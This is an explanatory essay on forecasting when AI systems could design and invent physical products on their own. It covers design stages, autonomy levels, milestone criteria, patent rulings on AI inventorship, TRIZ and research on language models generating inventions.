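# Forecasting when AI could design and invent products on its own, and how long training such systems might take

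## What designing and inventing a product involves

Product design means turning a practical need into instructions complete enough for someone else to build the product. Invention is the rarer case in which the design is also new, works, and would not have been obvious to a skilled person in the field. Engineers have used computers for decades, mostly for drawing and calculation, and in the last few years AI systems have started to make some of the design decisions. To do the whole job, an AI system would have to take a practical problem, draw on the record of past inventions, and reliably produce a working design without human correction.

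Some sources expect AI to design and invent products on its own within a few years, and others in a decade or more. Keil (2026), in *Superhuman Hardware Design Is The Easy Part*, an essay in the newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, expects superhuman hardware engineers soon, perhaps very soon. Sources that give a decade or more for invention itself are hard to find. The nearest is probably *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the technology radar of GESDA, a Geneva foundation for science and diplomacy. It puts significant advances in "world-modelling and embodied AI" (systems that predict how the physical world behaves, or act in it through a body) close to ten years away and calls them highly uncertain.

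These answers concern different achievements. Keil is talking about design files, and he says that models that can produce a good electromechanical design on the first attempt will still have a lot of work ahead of them. GESDA's estimate is about competence in the physical world. Someone could, without contradiction, expect AI to design faultless circuit boards in 2028 and expect a machine that invents, builds and field-tests a new kind of pump in 2040.

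### From a need to a manufactured product

The design of a battery-powered humidity sensor that hangs in a grain store in a plastic case and reports by radio, for example, starts with a farmer's need to find out that grain is damp before it goes mouldy. At this point the designer needs mostly local knowledge, such as how often anybody enters the store and who would change a battery, and little of it is in textbooks. The feedback comes from farmers, and it can mislead because people tend to describe a product they imagine instead of the problem they have.

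Requirements turn the need into checkable numbers: humidity to within three percentage points, a report every ten minutes, two years on one pair of AA cells, a case that keeps out dust. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), which covers uses of AI over the life of an industrial product, describes this step as breaking abstract requirements down into quantifiable metrics. The requirements also cover radio regulations and price.

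The concept is the choice of working principle, meaning how the device senses humidity, sends its readings and gets its energy. Rough arithmetic can settle much of this choice. A pair of AA cells in series holds about 2,500 milliamp-hours, so to last two years, or 17,520 hours, the device can draw an average of 0.14 milliamps. If the radio takes 40 milliamps for one second per report, reporting every ten minutes averages 0.067 milliamps. The sleeping electronics add another 0.01, for a total of about 0.08, which is well within the limit. With a report every minute, the average rises to 0.68 milliamps and the cells run out in about five months.

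The designer then chooses the actual parts, reading data sheets, comparing prices and checking that the sensor, radio chip and battery holder work together and are in stock. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which sorts engineering ability into six levels, puts knowledge of standard components' properties and the relevant design codes on the lowest level, recall. Even so, a missing part can hold up a project. Keil retells how a 2006 engine test of SpaceX's Falcon 1 rocket, on a Pacific island, had to wait for a capacitor from a shop roughly 6,000 miles away.

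Detailed design fixes every dimension and connection. For the case, the designer builds an exact three-dimensional model in computer-aided design (CAD) software, with dimensions set as parameters that anyone can change later. For the electronics, the designer draws a schematic, a diagram of which pin connects to which, and then lays out a printed circuit board (PCB), the flat board whose copper tracks make those connections. Layout requires geometry and some physics, because a track too close to the antenna can spoil the signal. Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) points out that turning a schematic into a finished board layout is one of many steps, and that most boards need validation by several independent engineers and stringent testing before a production run.

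Simulation is the first test of a design against a model of physics. Software predicts how the case bends when it falls and how far the signal carries, usually within minutes or hours. It catches errors that the eye misses, but it covers only the effects that somebody has programmed into it. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) reports that AI-generated CAD assemblies often look plausible but fail to do their job. The paper presents a framework that translates each requirement into a physical test made for the particular mechanism, since two mechanisms can perform the same function with different parts and movements. The framework then uses the simulation results to guide the next revision. One design got as far as a printed prototype, which a person used to retrieve a cup.

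The designer builds a prototype and tests it. Engineers measure power draw, signal quality, interference and heat. They check whether the device meets its specification and, separately, whether the specification meets the need. For example, the sensor might pass its bench tests but fail to transmit through three metres of damp grain, which absorbs radio waves. The radio would then need more power than the battery budget allows, so the device would need a larger battery and a larger case. Revisions like this can send the designer back to any earlier stage.

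A design can also cause problems in manufacture. If five parts are stacked inside a case and the drawings let each be 0.1 millimetres too thick, the stack can be 0.5 millimetres too tall. If the designer left only 0.3 millimetres of clearance, some cases will not close even though every part passed inspection. Keil describes this stacking of tolerances as a typical difficulty of assemblies. He also notes that much of the knowledge needed for manufacture is held by people. To cut a metal bracket, for example, a machinist has to choose the stock, clamping, tools and cutting strategy, and the results vary.

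Feedback gets slower and more expensive as the work proceeds. Errors also compound, and much of engineering practice exists to catch them. A designer, human or machine, who has a 90% chance of getting each of eight successive steps right will deliver a working product only 43% of the time (0.9 to the eighth power) if the errors are independent and nobody catches them.

### The machines that might do this work

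Most of these AI systems are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Many current models also handle images. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of learning, a computer runs through an enormous body of text and code, compares each prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. A model can learn a lot of written engineering this way, but it still mostly lacks experience of its own designs failing.

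Reinforcement learning supplies some of that. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic evaluator scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One attempt with its score is called an episode. An automatic evaluator is a program, usually a simulator, that scores a design without human judgement. For the humidity sensor, it could compute battery life and check that the case closes, but predicting whether a farmer would buy the sensor would be harder.

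An agent is a language model connected to tools. *From Prompt to Prototype* (2026) describes agents as models that plan, execute and verify multi-step tasks by operating external software. It treats radio engineering as a coding task. The agent writes scripts that drive the simulators, so the complete state of the design is source code that can be rerun.

Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* describes BenchCAD 2.0 as having a core of 100 withheld tests, in which a program compares the shape of parts, their position in an assembly and their electrical connections with reference answers. Scores on such tests measure how well an agent can reconstruct a design from drawings and views, but not how well it can choose a concept.

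### Optimising, designing, inventing

Optimisation starts from an existing design and looks for better values for its parameters. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), the agent receives a part with more than a thousand CAD parameters and may run up to 14 simulations. With each design it must submit its reasons and a prediction of the results, including the part's inner diameter and greatest strain. At the end it must also list any change it would have made but could not express with the controls. Such changes fall outside optimisation, because someone else has already decided what can vary.

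Optimisation can be very valuable. In a November 2026 post on chip design, OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the area of logic cells by about 13% in one unit of its own chip and 10% in another. The units kept their function, and the models did not have to work out what the chip was for.

Designing a known kind of product is a wider task because the designer must choose the parts and their arrangement, though others have solved similar problems before. The agent in *From Prompt to Prototype* chose the board material, designed an antenna and a two-stage amplifier, drew the board and generated the fabrication files. Antennas and amplifiers of this sort are familiar, so the difficulty was in making the whole sequence of decisions needed to get a board ready for manufacture. *On the Evaluation of Engineering Artificial General Intelligence* makes a related distinction between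 forward reasoning, in which an engineer analyses a given design, and reverse reasoning, in which the engineer works back from a desired behaviour or an observed failure to a design. The top three of its six levels require reverse reasoning.

For invention there is an older scheme, by the design researcher John Gero. Rosenthal and Niggemann (2022), in *Problem examination for AI methods in product design*, restate it in terms of variables, the properties that describe a product. In routine design the designer has all the necessary knowledge at the outset. In innovative design a known variable takes an unexpected value: a quadcopter is a helicopter with four lifting rotors where people had expected one. Creative design introduces a variable that was not there before, as when Marconi sent signals by radio wave in a world of wires and visual signals. They propose two measures:

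I = (number of variables with unexpected values) / (number of all variables)

C = (number of new variables) / (number of all variables)

If 40 variables describe the humidity sensor and one of them is new, C is 1/40, or 0.025. The formulas make the distinction exact, but they count a trivial new variable the same as an important one. Early radio would have scored low on C if the count also included every battery and switch. Rosenthal and Niggemann add, following the philosopher Margaret Boden, that a creative solution has to be valuable, since otherwise a random-number generator would count as creative. Boden also distinguishes what is new to its creator from what is new to the world.

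Gregor and Hevner offer a different classification, which *Theory and Practice of Algorithm Engineering* (2021) applies to algorithms. They call a better solution to an established problem an improvement, and an established solution applied to a new problem an exaptation. They reserve the word invention for a new solution to a new problem. That is narrower than ordinary usage, since a much better mousetrap can earn a patent even though catching mice is an old problem.

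Rosenthal and Niggemann remark that once a new variable has entered a class of designs, it becomes part of existing knowledge, and the next designer who uses it is doing routine work. For forecasting, this matters more than the formulas, because a system could reproduce many past inventions without inventing anything. A fair test therefore has to fix the date from which novelty counts.

### Who makes the decisions

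A machine can do any of these tasks with varying amounts of human help. An assistant does the part of the work that a person assigns to it. SlashGear's *This AI Designed An 843-Part Computer* describes an example in which an engineer drew the schematic, selected all the components and set the constraints. Quilter's software then laid out the two boards, and engineers spent 38.5 hours cleaning up the result. Quilter says a comparable job takes 428 hours without AI. That is a large saving if the comparison is fair, but the software did only the layout, not the whole design as the headline suggests.

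A supervised agent carries out many stages itself while people steer and check its work. One example is the voice-controlled device that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, designed in 2026. According to Innovation Post, two employees guided the iterations and checked the results but did not edit the files.

Autonomous design means producing a complete, buildable design from a stated problem without human edits. Some supervision amounts to editing. A supervisor who tells the agent to move the connector four millimetres to the left has effectively edited the design, whereas one who only reports that the prototype overheats has supplied a test result.

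Published scales define levels of design automation differently. *An LLM-enabled Multi-Agent Autonomous Mechatronics Design Framework* (2025) uses a scale from fully manual design at level 0 to end-to-end automation at level 4. At level 2, the system handles tasks within one discipline while people manage integration and validation. At level 3, people provide only high-level supervision and the final evaluation. When the framework was used to design a water-quality monitoring device, human feedback guided the agents through ambiguous choices, so the process fell short of level 4.

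A single number for a whole workflow can also mislead. *ZGCM-1* (2026) rates the autonomy of AI in eleven tasks involved in developing a language model. Deployment and running experiments reached level 4, at which the AI plans and iterates within goals that people set, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm reached level 2. The work was software research, and the team rated itself by consensus. Still, the ratings suggest that design decisions may be among the last that people hand over.

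*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines its five levels by the user's role and treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from capability. A company may keep a person involved when an agent hardly needs one, or let a weak agent run alone. Measuring what a system can do unaided therefore requires running it without human help and counting the designs that work.

### What a date means, and what "how long" means

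A careful forecast of when an event will happen is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that it will have happened by each year. Imagine a forecaster who gives autonomous design of simple products a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2045, leaving 20% for later or never. Her median is the end of 2032, because she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by then. An enthusiast can quote her 30% to suggest the event is three years away, while a sceptic can quote her last 20% to suggest it is two decades away. A second forecaster with the same median might put 90% of the probability between 2030 and 2035, and would have far more reason to be surprised if the event still hadn't happened in 2036.

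The question "How long would it take to train such a system?" is also ambiguous. The shortest time it could refer to is the length of the training run, one continuous period of computing that adjusts a model's parameters. Developers can plan this length, which depends on the amount of computation and the number of chips.

Training time can also include the time needed to gather data and feedback. Suppose a model has to learn from 10,000 scored designs. If a simulator scores each design in a minute and 1,000 copies run side by side, the scoring takes ten minutes. If each design needs a physical prototype that takes three weeks to make and test, and a laboratory has 100 benches, scoring them all takes 300 weeks, or nearly six years. In reinforcement learning, the tests happen during the training run, so slow tests lengthen it. Drug development is an extreme case from outside engineering. Feedback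 is so slow that drugs that win approval through clinical trials by 2030 are already in the development pipeline, according to Epoch AI's *AI 2030*. Software and mathematics have fewer experimental bottlenecks, and Epoch AI considers them especially likely to benefit from AI progress.

The longest reading of "training time" includes the research needed to find a method, data and tests that make a successful training run possible. For the grain-store sensor, somebody would have to discover how to score a concept before anyone has built it, and how to make the score hard to cheat. Nobody can schedule such discoveries the way they can schedule computer time. A developer who estimates "a few months" and a sceptic who estimates "ten years" may both be right, if the developer means the training run and the sceptic means the research.

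## Defining the milestone so that it can be judged

A developer and a sceptic who are both forecasting the training run may mean different things by success. One might mean a circuit board that works when plugged in, and the other a product nobody has thought of before, ready for a factory to make. To settle the forecast, they need resolution criteria, which are written tests for whether a system has reached the milestone.

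The claim "AI can invent products" has no such tests. On a generous reading, it came true by 2018, when the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and an emergency light that he says his AI system DABUS devised alone. On a strict reading, it requires a machine that can do this for almost any practical problem, and two products are weak evidence of that. The two readings differ on five points: which problems count, how new the design must be, how useful it must be, how often the system must succeed, and how much people may help.

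### The class of problems

"Household products" covers both a coat hook and a washing machine. A system might correctly design 98% of simple plastic and metal parts, 60% of small electronic devices and 10% of machines with several moving parts. It would score 88% on a test set containing these in the proportions 80, 15 and 5, but only 56% on a set with equal numbers of each. Two forecasters using these different sets could each call theirs representative and disagree about whether the milestone had nearly arrived.

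The choice of problems also matters because researchers tend to pick ones their method can solve. *Definition of "Human-Competitive"*, a page of criteria for judging machine results, describes the problems used to demonstrate AI research as often being "contrived toy problems" with little relevance to scientists or engineers outside the field. Evaluators can avoid this by collecting problems from people who have them, after the developer has stopped changing the system. If the problems were published earlier, developers might train on them.

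The milestones at the end of this section cover physical products with between 5 and 100 different parts, which an ordinary contract manufacturer can make and a laboratory can test within three months. One third are mechanical, one third are electronic, and one third combine the two. The grain-store humidity sensor is included, but drugs, aircraft and pure software are not. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, and forecasters can change them, provided they do so before giving a date.

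### Novelty

Patent offices have the most practice in deciding whether something is new. The European Patent Office's *T 0528/25* (2026) restates the European rules, under which an invention must be new, have an industrial application and involve an inventive step. An invention involves an inventive step if it is not obvious to a person skilled in the field who knows the prior art, which is roughly everything public before the filing date. The American tests similarly require an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious. The tests apply to the design, not to its maker. The European decision repeats an earlier ruling that "how the invention was made apparently plays no role".

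John Koza of Stanford University worked on genetic programming, a technique that breeds programs or designs by variation and selection, and needed a way to judge when its results deserved a human designer's respect. He called a machine result "human-competitive" if it met any one of eight criteria. The annual Humies prizes, which began in 2004, used this list until 2026, and the Humies' *Human-Competitive Awards 2004 – Present* prints it beside its replacement. A result could qualify by matching or improving on a previously patented invention, or by being patentable today. It could also equal a result that had once counted as an achievement in its field, solve a problem of indisputable difficulty, or be competitive with people in a regulated contest. Koza was more lenient in a keynote speech on his research, where he said that a result "slightly worse" than the product of years of human work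 could count as competitive.

Since 2026 the prizes have used four criteria, and equalling old work is no longer enough. A result must be patentable today, appear in a peer-reviewed journal as a new scientific result, beat the latest human solution to a long-standing or unsolved problem, or win a regulated contest outright. The table applies the three standards to some imaginary results, each judged only on what the first column describes.

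| Result | Patent tests | Koza's eight criteria | Criteria since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-creates an old patented device | Fails, not new | Passes | Fails |
| Improves a patented device by an obvious step | Fails, obvious | Passes | Passes only if it beats the latest human solution to a long-standing problem |
| Wins a regulated contest with a familiar design | Fails, not new | Passes | Passes |
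| Solves a problem in a new, non-obvious way that nobody will pay for | Can pass | Passes | Passes |

The first row shows that the difficulty of a criterion depends on what the system was trained on. In a 2010 review of genetic programming, Koza reported that most of the results that duplicated the function of earlier patents did so with novel solutions. A search program with no library of patents shows real ability when it arrives at a patented function again, whereas a language model trained on the patent may only be reproducing it. The older criterion was therefore reasonable for Koza's programs but would be far too easy for a system trained on records of past inventions.

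None of these standards includes a success rate. A prize jury or a patent examiner judges one result and doesn't count the system's failed attempts.

If skilled engineers routinely work with AI, more designs become obvious to them, so a milestone judged by the standard of the day would get harder to meet over time. The novelty test used here therefore keeps the standard fixed at what would be obvious to a skilled engineer working without AI. Three patent professionals, who do not know whether a person or a machine made the design, search everything that was public on the day the system received the problem. The design passes if at least two of them find a working feature that is new and not obvious by that standard.

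### What an AI inventor on a patent would show

The question "Will a patent name an AI as its inventor before 2030?" would be easy to resolve, because patent registers are public and the answer is yes or no. But Thaler's years of attempts to have his AI system, DABUS, named as an inventor suggest that the answer would not necessarily show whether an AI can invent on its own. He told the patent offices that DABUS had received only general training in the field, had conceived two products independently and had itself recognised that they were new. One of them, a container, has a fractal surface that helps with insulation and stacking, according to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*.

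Patent offices and courts reached different decisions about the same machine and the same products. South Africa granted the patent, but its office does not examine claims about inventorship in international applications of this kind (The IPKat, *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim*, 2025). In Australia, a single judge accepted that a machine could be an inventor, but a larger panel of judges overturned him. The American, British and European offices all refused.

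The British courts assumed that Thaler's account was true because the patent office had no power to question it. The High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) quotes Lord Kitchin of the Supreme Court, who wrote that the question whether DABUS had in fact created the inventions had "never been investigated". A ruling in Thaler's favour would therefore have added no evidence about what DABUS could do.

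The US Patent and Trademark Office set out the American position in *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, issued in November 2025. The new guidance withdrew guidance from February 2024 that had applied a test for joint inventors, which weighs how much each person contributed, to work done with AI. The office now says that this test does not apply when one person works with a machine, because a machine cannot be a joint inventor. Examiners ask whether the person conceived the invention, meaning that he or she had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The office treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even when they generate ideas, and examiners should reject any application that lists one as an inventor.

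This makes patent counts harder to use in forecasting. If a machine turns a one-line request into a finished design, it is hard to see which person conceived it, and on a plain reading of the guidance nobody could properly claim the patent. Honest applicants might therefore file fewer applications as the machines improved. But the patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so less scrupulous applicants would probably file as before.

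The UK Supreme Court held in *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine, DABUS, gave Thaler no right to a patent. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. Two days after the judgment, Thaler named himself as inventor on a related application but still stated that DABUS had conceived the invention. In September 2025, the High Court called this statement of inventorship obviously defective. A London judge refused him again that November, as Vioque reported in *Thaler Loses Appeal In AI-Patent Inventor Case* (2025).

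The IPKat notes that the High Court had some sympathy for Thaler as a victim of his own honesty, since other applicants can name a person as the inventor of a machine's invention without facing the same scrutiny. Counsel for the patent office had told the Supreme Court that the office would not have asked "was it really him?" if the form had named Thaler as the inventor.

The European Patent Office's board of appeal similarly held in February 2026 that a machine cannot be an inventor. The office can still grant patents on inventions developed with AI if the applicant names a person as the inventor, and it does not check whether the name is right. Thaler lost because his papers named him in one place and credited DABUS in another. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had accepted almost the same wording. The European Patent Office's *Abstract on Article 081 EPC for the decision T0528/25 of 05.02.2026*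 attributes the difference partly to the German form, which also serves applicants who are the sole inventor, and on which Thaler had expressly stated that inventor and applicant were the same.

So a parliament could bring about the event in the question by amending a statute, without any change in AI. AI could also design half the world's new products while every patent still named a human inventor. Counting patents on AI-made inventions would not help either, because applicants in these three systems can omit the AI's role from their applications.

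### Usefulness

A sensor can meet its specification and still be a bad purchase. If it costs €400, lasts five years and saves a farmer €60 of grain a year, the farmer loses €100 by buying it. One forecaster would say the AI system had designed a useful product because the sensor works, while another would wait until farmers bought it.

Under American patent law, an inventor has conceived an invention once anyone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research, even if there is no prototype yet. A patent is therefore poor evidence that a product works, let alone that it is worth its price. Sales are too demanding a test, because they depend on advertising, distribution and luck as well as on the design.

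A workable standard lies between these. The person with the problem describes the need and sets a maximum cost. Independent engineers write acceptance tests before the system starts, and keep some hidden. For the humidity sensor, one hidden test might be to send a reading through three metres of damp grain. The system has to work out from the description that the sensor will hang in grain, as a competent human engineer would. If the developer wrote the tests, or the system could see them all, a high score might show only that the design fits the tests.

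### Reliability

A demonstration shows that a system can succeed once, but not how many attempts it took. Errors also compound, so a system is more likely to fail over twenty stages than over eight. If it gets each of twenty stages right 95% of the time, it completes all twenty in 0.95²⁰ of cases, or 36%. At 99% per stage, the figure is 82%. To complete the whole job 90% of the time, it has to get each stage right about 99.5% of the time.

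As before, this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, and neither assumption is quite true. If the system fails mostly on a few hard problems, it will complete more of the other designs. A system that makes errors in 5% of stages, but finds and repairs four out of five of them, succeeds at 99% of stages. Multiplying the success rates of the stages is therefore too pessimistic for a system that tests and repairs its own work, though it gives a reasonable warning about one that doesn't.

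Measuring reliability takes more attempts than most demonstrations contain. If a system's true success rate is 90%, the chance of *n* successes in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 29, where it is 4.7%. A run of 29 successes therefore shows at least 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 99% reliability at the same confidence takes 299 successes in a row. If the system fails once, showing 90% takes 46 attempts instead of 29. In a set of 100 attempts, it needs at least 96 successes to show 90%.

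"90% reliable" can thus mean two different test results. If it means 90 successes out of 100, a system with a true rate of 90% passes about 58% of the time. If it means 96 out of 100, the same system passes only about 2% of the time, and even one with a true rate of 95% passes less than half the time. A developer would want a true rate of about 97% or 98% before taking the stricter test. Forecasters who don't say which they mean could give dates years apart for this reason alone.

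The attempts must also be separate problems, because thirty variations on a phone stand are closer to one problem than to thirty. If building and testing each design costs €20,000, a set of 100 costs €2 million and a set of 299 costs about €6 million. The milestones below are set at 90% mainly because of this cost. For a medical device, 90% would be far too low, but a company could probably accept it for a garden tool, since it would test the product before selling it anyway.

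### Permitted human help

Autonomous design, as defined earlier, excludes human edits, but people can still contribute a lot, most simply by choosing among a system's designs. If the system that succeeds 36% of the time produces five designs for each problem, and the attempts are independent, at least one works in 89% of cases. An engineer who picks that one makes the system seem much better at design than it is. The 89% counts as the system's own success rate only if it runs the simulations and picks the design itself.

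Court rulings are not much help in deciding when an AI system has invented something on its own. The European Patent Office summarises a German ruling under which a person can be the inventor if their contribution, whatever its type or intensity, significantly influenced the overall success. A Swiss court accepted Thaler as inventor because he had at least helped to supply data and train DABUS, accepted the finished solutions and recognised that they were inventions. By that standard no system would ever count as inventing alone, since somebody always trains it and somebody receives the result.

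The idea of conception in American patent law is more helpful, although it is meant to rule out machines as inventors. It distinguishes supplying a goal from supplying a particular solution. Under that distinction, people in a test of autonomous design may state the problem, answer questions about the need, buy parts, build what the files describe and report measurements. They may not suggest a cause for a failure, propose a change, choose between candidate designs or rewrite the problem after a bad result.

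Some cases are hard to judge. The two employees who guided GPT-6 Astra's voice-controlled device edited no files, so whether the model designed it on its own depends on what they told the model, which only a complete log of their messages could show. Builders can also help without noticing. For example, an experienced machinist who sees a hole in an impossible place may drill it somewhere else. Builders should therefore record every departure from the design files. A departure counts as an edit if it changes the product, but ordinary workshop decisions, such as how to clamp the metal, do not count.

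### Three milestones

The three wordings below combine these choices. Under each, the rules on human help apply, and the system may build and test up to three prototypes per problem before submitting its final design.

Milestone A is reached when an AI system receives a written problem from the class described above and produces a complete design for a known kind of product. No person may edit the design, and a prototype built from the design files must pass all the acceptance tests. One documented success is enough, and the design need not be new.

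To reach Milestone B, an AI system must solve at least 96 of 100 problems that it has not seen before, drawn from the whole class in equal thirds. A problem counts as solved if an outside manufacturer makes a batch of twenty units from the files without changing the design, the units pass the acceptance tests, and the cost stays under the limit. Solving 96 problems shows a success rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence.

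Milestone C has the same conditions as milestone B, except that a search must have found no adequate existing product for any of the 100 problems, and a design must also pass the novelty test to count as a success. The problems are restricted in this way because the best answer to many practical needs is a product already on the market, and a system should not be penalized for finding it.

The date of each milestone is the day independent judges publish a passing result. This adds a delay, perhaps a long one for B and C, because somebody has to pay for the test. A forecaster who thinks the ability will exist in 2029 and the test will take a year to organise and run should answer 2030.

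A system that passes B has in practice passed A many times, and C is B with harder problems and one more condition. So for any given year, a forecaster should rate B no more likely than A, and C no more likely than B.

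## How machines produce inventions, from past records and by search

Under milestone C, a design must be new and must also work. Machines can produce new designs in two main ways. They can learn from a large corpus of recorded inventions, chiefly patents, and apply old solutions to new problems. Or they can search, which means generating many candidate designs, scoring each with an automatic evaluator, and repeatedly varying the best. Past records are a rich source of ideas but provide no test of a new design. Search does test every candidate, but only against the scoring criteria that people have chosen.

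### Principles taken from patents by hand

People derived rules for inventing from patents long before computers could. Genrich Altshuller began to develop TRIZ, a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving", in 1946, while assessing invention proposals for the Soviet navy's Caspian flotilla. He noticed that in many hard problems, improving one property of a system makes another worse, which he called a technical contradiction. After reviewing about 200,000 patent abstracts, he set most of them aside as routine improvements and studied some 40,000 to see how the inventors had overcome their contradictions. He found similar solutions in unrelated industries and reduced them to forty inventive principles.

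A designer looks up the right principle in a table called the contradiction matrix. *Enhancing Creativity in 3D Generative Design via a TRIZ-Inspired Text-to-CAD Framework* (2026) describes this table, which pairs each of 39 features that a designer might want to improve with each of the same 39 features that might get worse as a result. This gives 1,482 possible conflicts between two different features, and the cells list principles that have resolved such conflicts before.

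Suppose the farmer wants to push the humidity sensor three metres into a heap of grain on the end of a steel lance. A solid rod 20 millimetres thick is strong enough but weighs about 7.4 kilograms, which is heavy to carry up a ladder. The feature to improve is strength, and the feature that gets worse is the weight of a moving object. For this pair, the matrix lists segmentation, which means dividing an object into separate parts, among other recommended principles.

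The designer still has to work out what to divide. One answer is to replace the solid rod with three thin rods held apart by braces, like a radio mast. Resistance to bending depends on the section modulus, which for a solid rod of radius *r* is π*r*³/4, or 785 cubic millimetres here. For three rods of radius *s* and cross-section *a*, spaced evenly at a distance *d* from the centre line, it is about 1.5*ad*²/(*d* + *s*). Three rods 5 millimetres thick, each 30 millimetres from the centre, give 816 cubic millimetres and weigh 1.4 kilograms without the braces. If the braces keep the thin rods from buckling, the new lance is slightly stronger and several kilograms lighter.

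It is also 65 millimetres wide, so pushing it three metres into grain would take far more force. The matrix contains no warning about this, and every number in the example came from ordinary structural mechanics. TRIZ helps designers consider kinds of solutions they might have overlooked. Samsung, Intel and other large companies credit it with patents and savings, though these claims are mostly self-reported.

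The method, like any system that learns from patents, also has a statistical weakness. Patents show how often inventors succeeded with a principle but not how often they tried it. If 300 patents use segmentation and 100 use a counterweight, segmentation looks three times as promising. But if inventors tried segmentation 6,000 times and counterweights 200 times, segmentation worked in 5% of attempts and counterweights in 50%.

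Language models can now do the reading that took Altshuller years. *TRIZ-RAGNER* (2026) presents a system in which a language model, guided by a database of TRIZ knowledge, picks out the improving and worsening features from the text of a patent. *IdeaForge* (2026) starts from an idea instead. It gives a language model the text of the idea and asks for the contradiction in it and two of the forty principles that might resolve it. The software then links the contradiction and principles to a draft patent claim, so a reader can trace where the claim came from. This helps a patent attorney, but it doesn't make the claimed device more likely to work.

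### The same purpose by a different mechanism

Altshuller's principles are few and very general. A designer may get more from a specific earlier product that solved a similar problem in another field, if she can find it. Keyword search is poor at finding such products because descriptions from different fields share few words. Hope, Kittur and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Innovation Through Analogy Mining*, avoided this problem by splitting each product description into its purpose (what the product is for) and its mechanism (how it works).

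The researchers used 8,500 product ideas from Quirky, a website where members of the public submitted inventions, often in rough notes. Four paid online workers read each description and highlighted the words about purpose and the words about mechanism. The researchers turned the highlighted words into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. For each product, they averaged the vectors of the five most distinctive purpose words to get a purpose vector of 300 numbers, and did the same for mechanism. They then trained a neural network to predict both vectors from the plain text, so that nobody would have to highlight new descriptions.

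With the two vectors, a computer can look for the product whose purpose is closest to that of a given product, among all those whose mechanism differs by at least a set amount. For vectors of length one, a simple measure of similarity is to multiply the matching numbers and add up the results. A total of 1 means that the vectors are identical. Take the grain-store sensor and, to keep the arithmetic short, purpose vectors with only two numbers:

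| Product | Purpose vector | Purpose similarity to the sensor | Mechanism similarity to the sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain-store humidity sensor | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cellar hygrometer | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Probe that finds hot spots in compost | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Phone case | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.10 |

If the rule excludes any mechanism with a similarity above 0.3, the hygrometer is eliminated and the compost probe ranks first. This would mean measuring heat instead of moisture, which is sensible because damp grain warms up as mould grows in it. But the farmer wanted to know before the mould started, and comparing vectors cannot establish whether the heat comes early enough.

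Hope and colleagues first checked whether their vectors found real analogies. Of the pairs ranked in the top 1% for similar mechanism, workers had marked 74% as analogous, compared with 63% for the best conventional text search. They then tested whether the analogies helped people invent by asking 38 online workers to redesign existing products, such as a phone case that charges the phone. Each participant thought alone for a minute, then received twelve other products as inspiration and had six more minutes. Depending on the task, the same person received products with a similar purpose but different mechanisms, products found by keyword search, or products picked at random. Five graduate students then judged whether each of the 749 resulting ideas used a new mechanism, served the original purpose and was feasible with existing technology.

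An idea counted as good if at least three of the five judges accepted it. For products that appeared under all three conditions, 38% of ideas were good with analogies, 22% with random products and 21% with keyword results. When only two judges had to accept an idea, the figures were 46%, 37% and 30%. One participant who had seen a suit that generates electricity from body movement proposed a phone case that charges as its owner moves.

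The effect is large for such a simple intervention, though 38 people is a small sample. However, the participants came up with the inventions. The software found the suit, and a person saw how it could apply to a phone case. The judges' feasibility test was also lenient, since an idea only had to be possible with existing technology and not defy physics.

### Language models as inventors

A language model can both find an analogy and apply it. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*, Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack. In one condition they had to borrow a property from a randomly chosen source, such as a cactus, and in the other they started from an unmet need. About a thousand online raters scored the 2,800 ideas.

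People had more original ideas when they borrowed. The models were more original than people on average, but borrowing gave them no overall benefit. Liu and colleagues had suggested in advance that borrowing might not help models, because training on text from every field may already put most analogies within their reach. Only the highest-rated models gained from it, and only from the more distant half of the pairings. The models tended to carry over how the source worked, while people often copied how it looked. These results are good evidence that the supply of original-sounding ideas is no longer a bottleneck, especially since the seven models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now well behind the best.

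The same training can also hold a model back. In *The Value of Not Knowing*, D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) point out that models favour the dominant approach in a field. They tested small models that each lacked knowledge of one subject: dental hygiene, vaccination or one of two machine-learning techniques. For some models, they removed every text on the subject before training. For others, they continued training without the subject until the model had mostly forgotten it. These models produced ideas that scored higher for novelty and usefulness than those of ordinary models of the same size.

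A much larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then developed the ideas into concrete proposals. It needed explicit instructions to stick to the original idea. Without them, it drifted back to conventional solutions. Because only small models generated the ideas, and the experiment measured ideas rather than results, it is weak evidence about the largest models. Still, it suggests that a system with a perfect memory of the patent record might do well on milestone B, which accepts familiar designs, and less well on milestone C.

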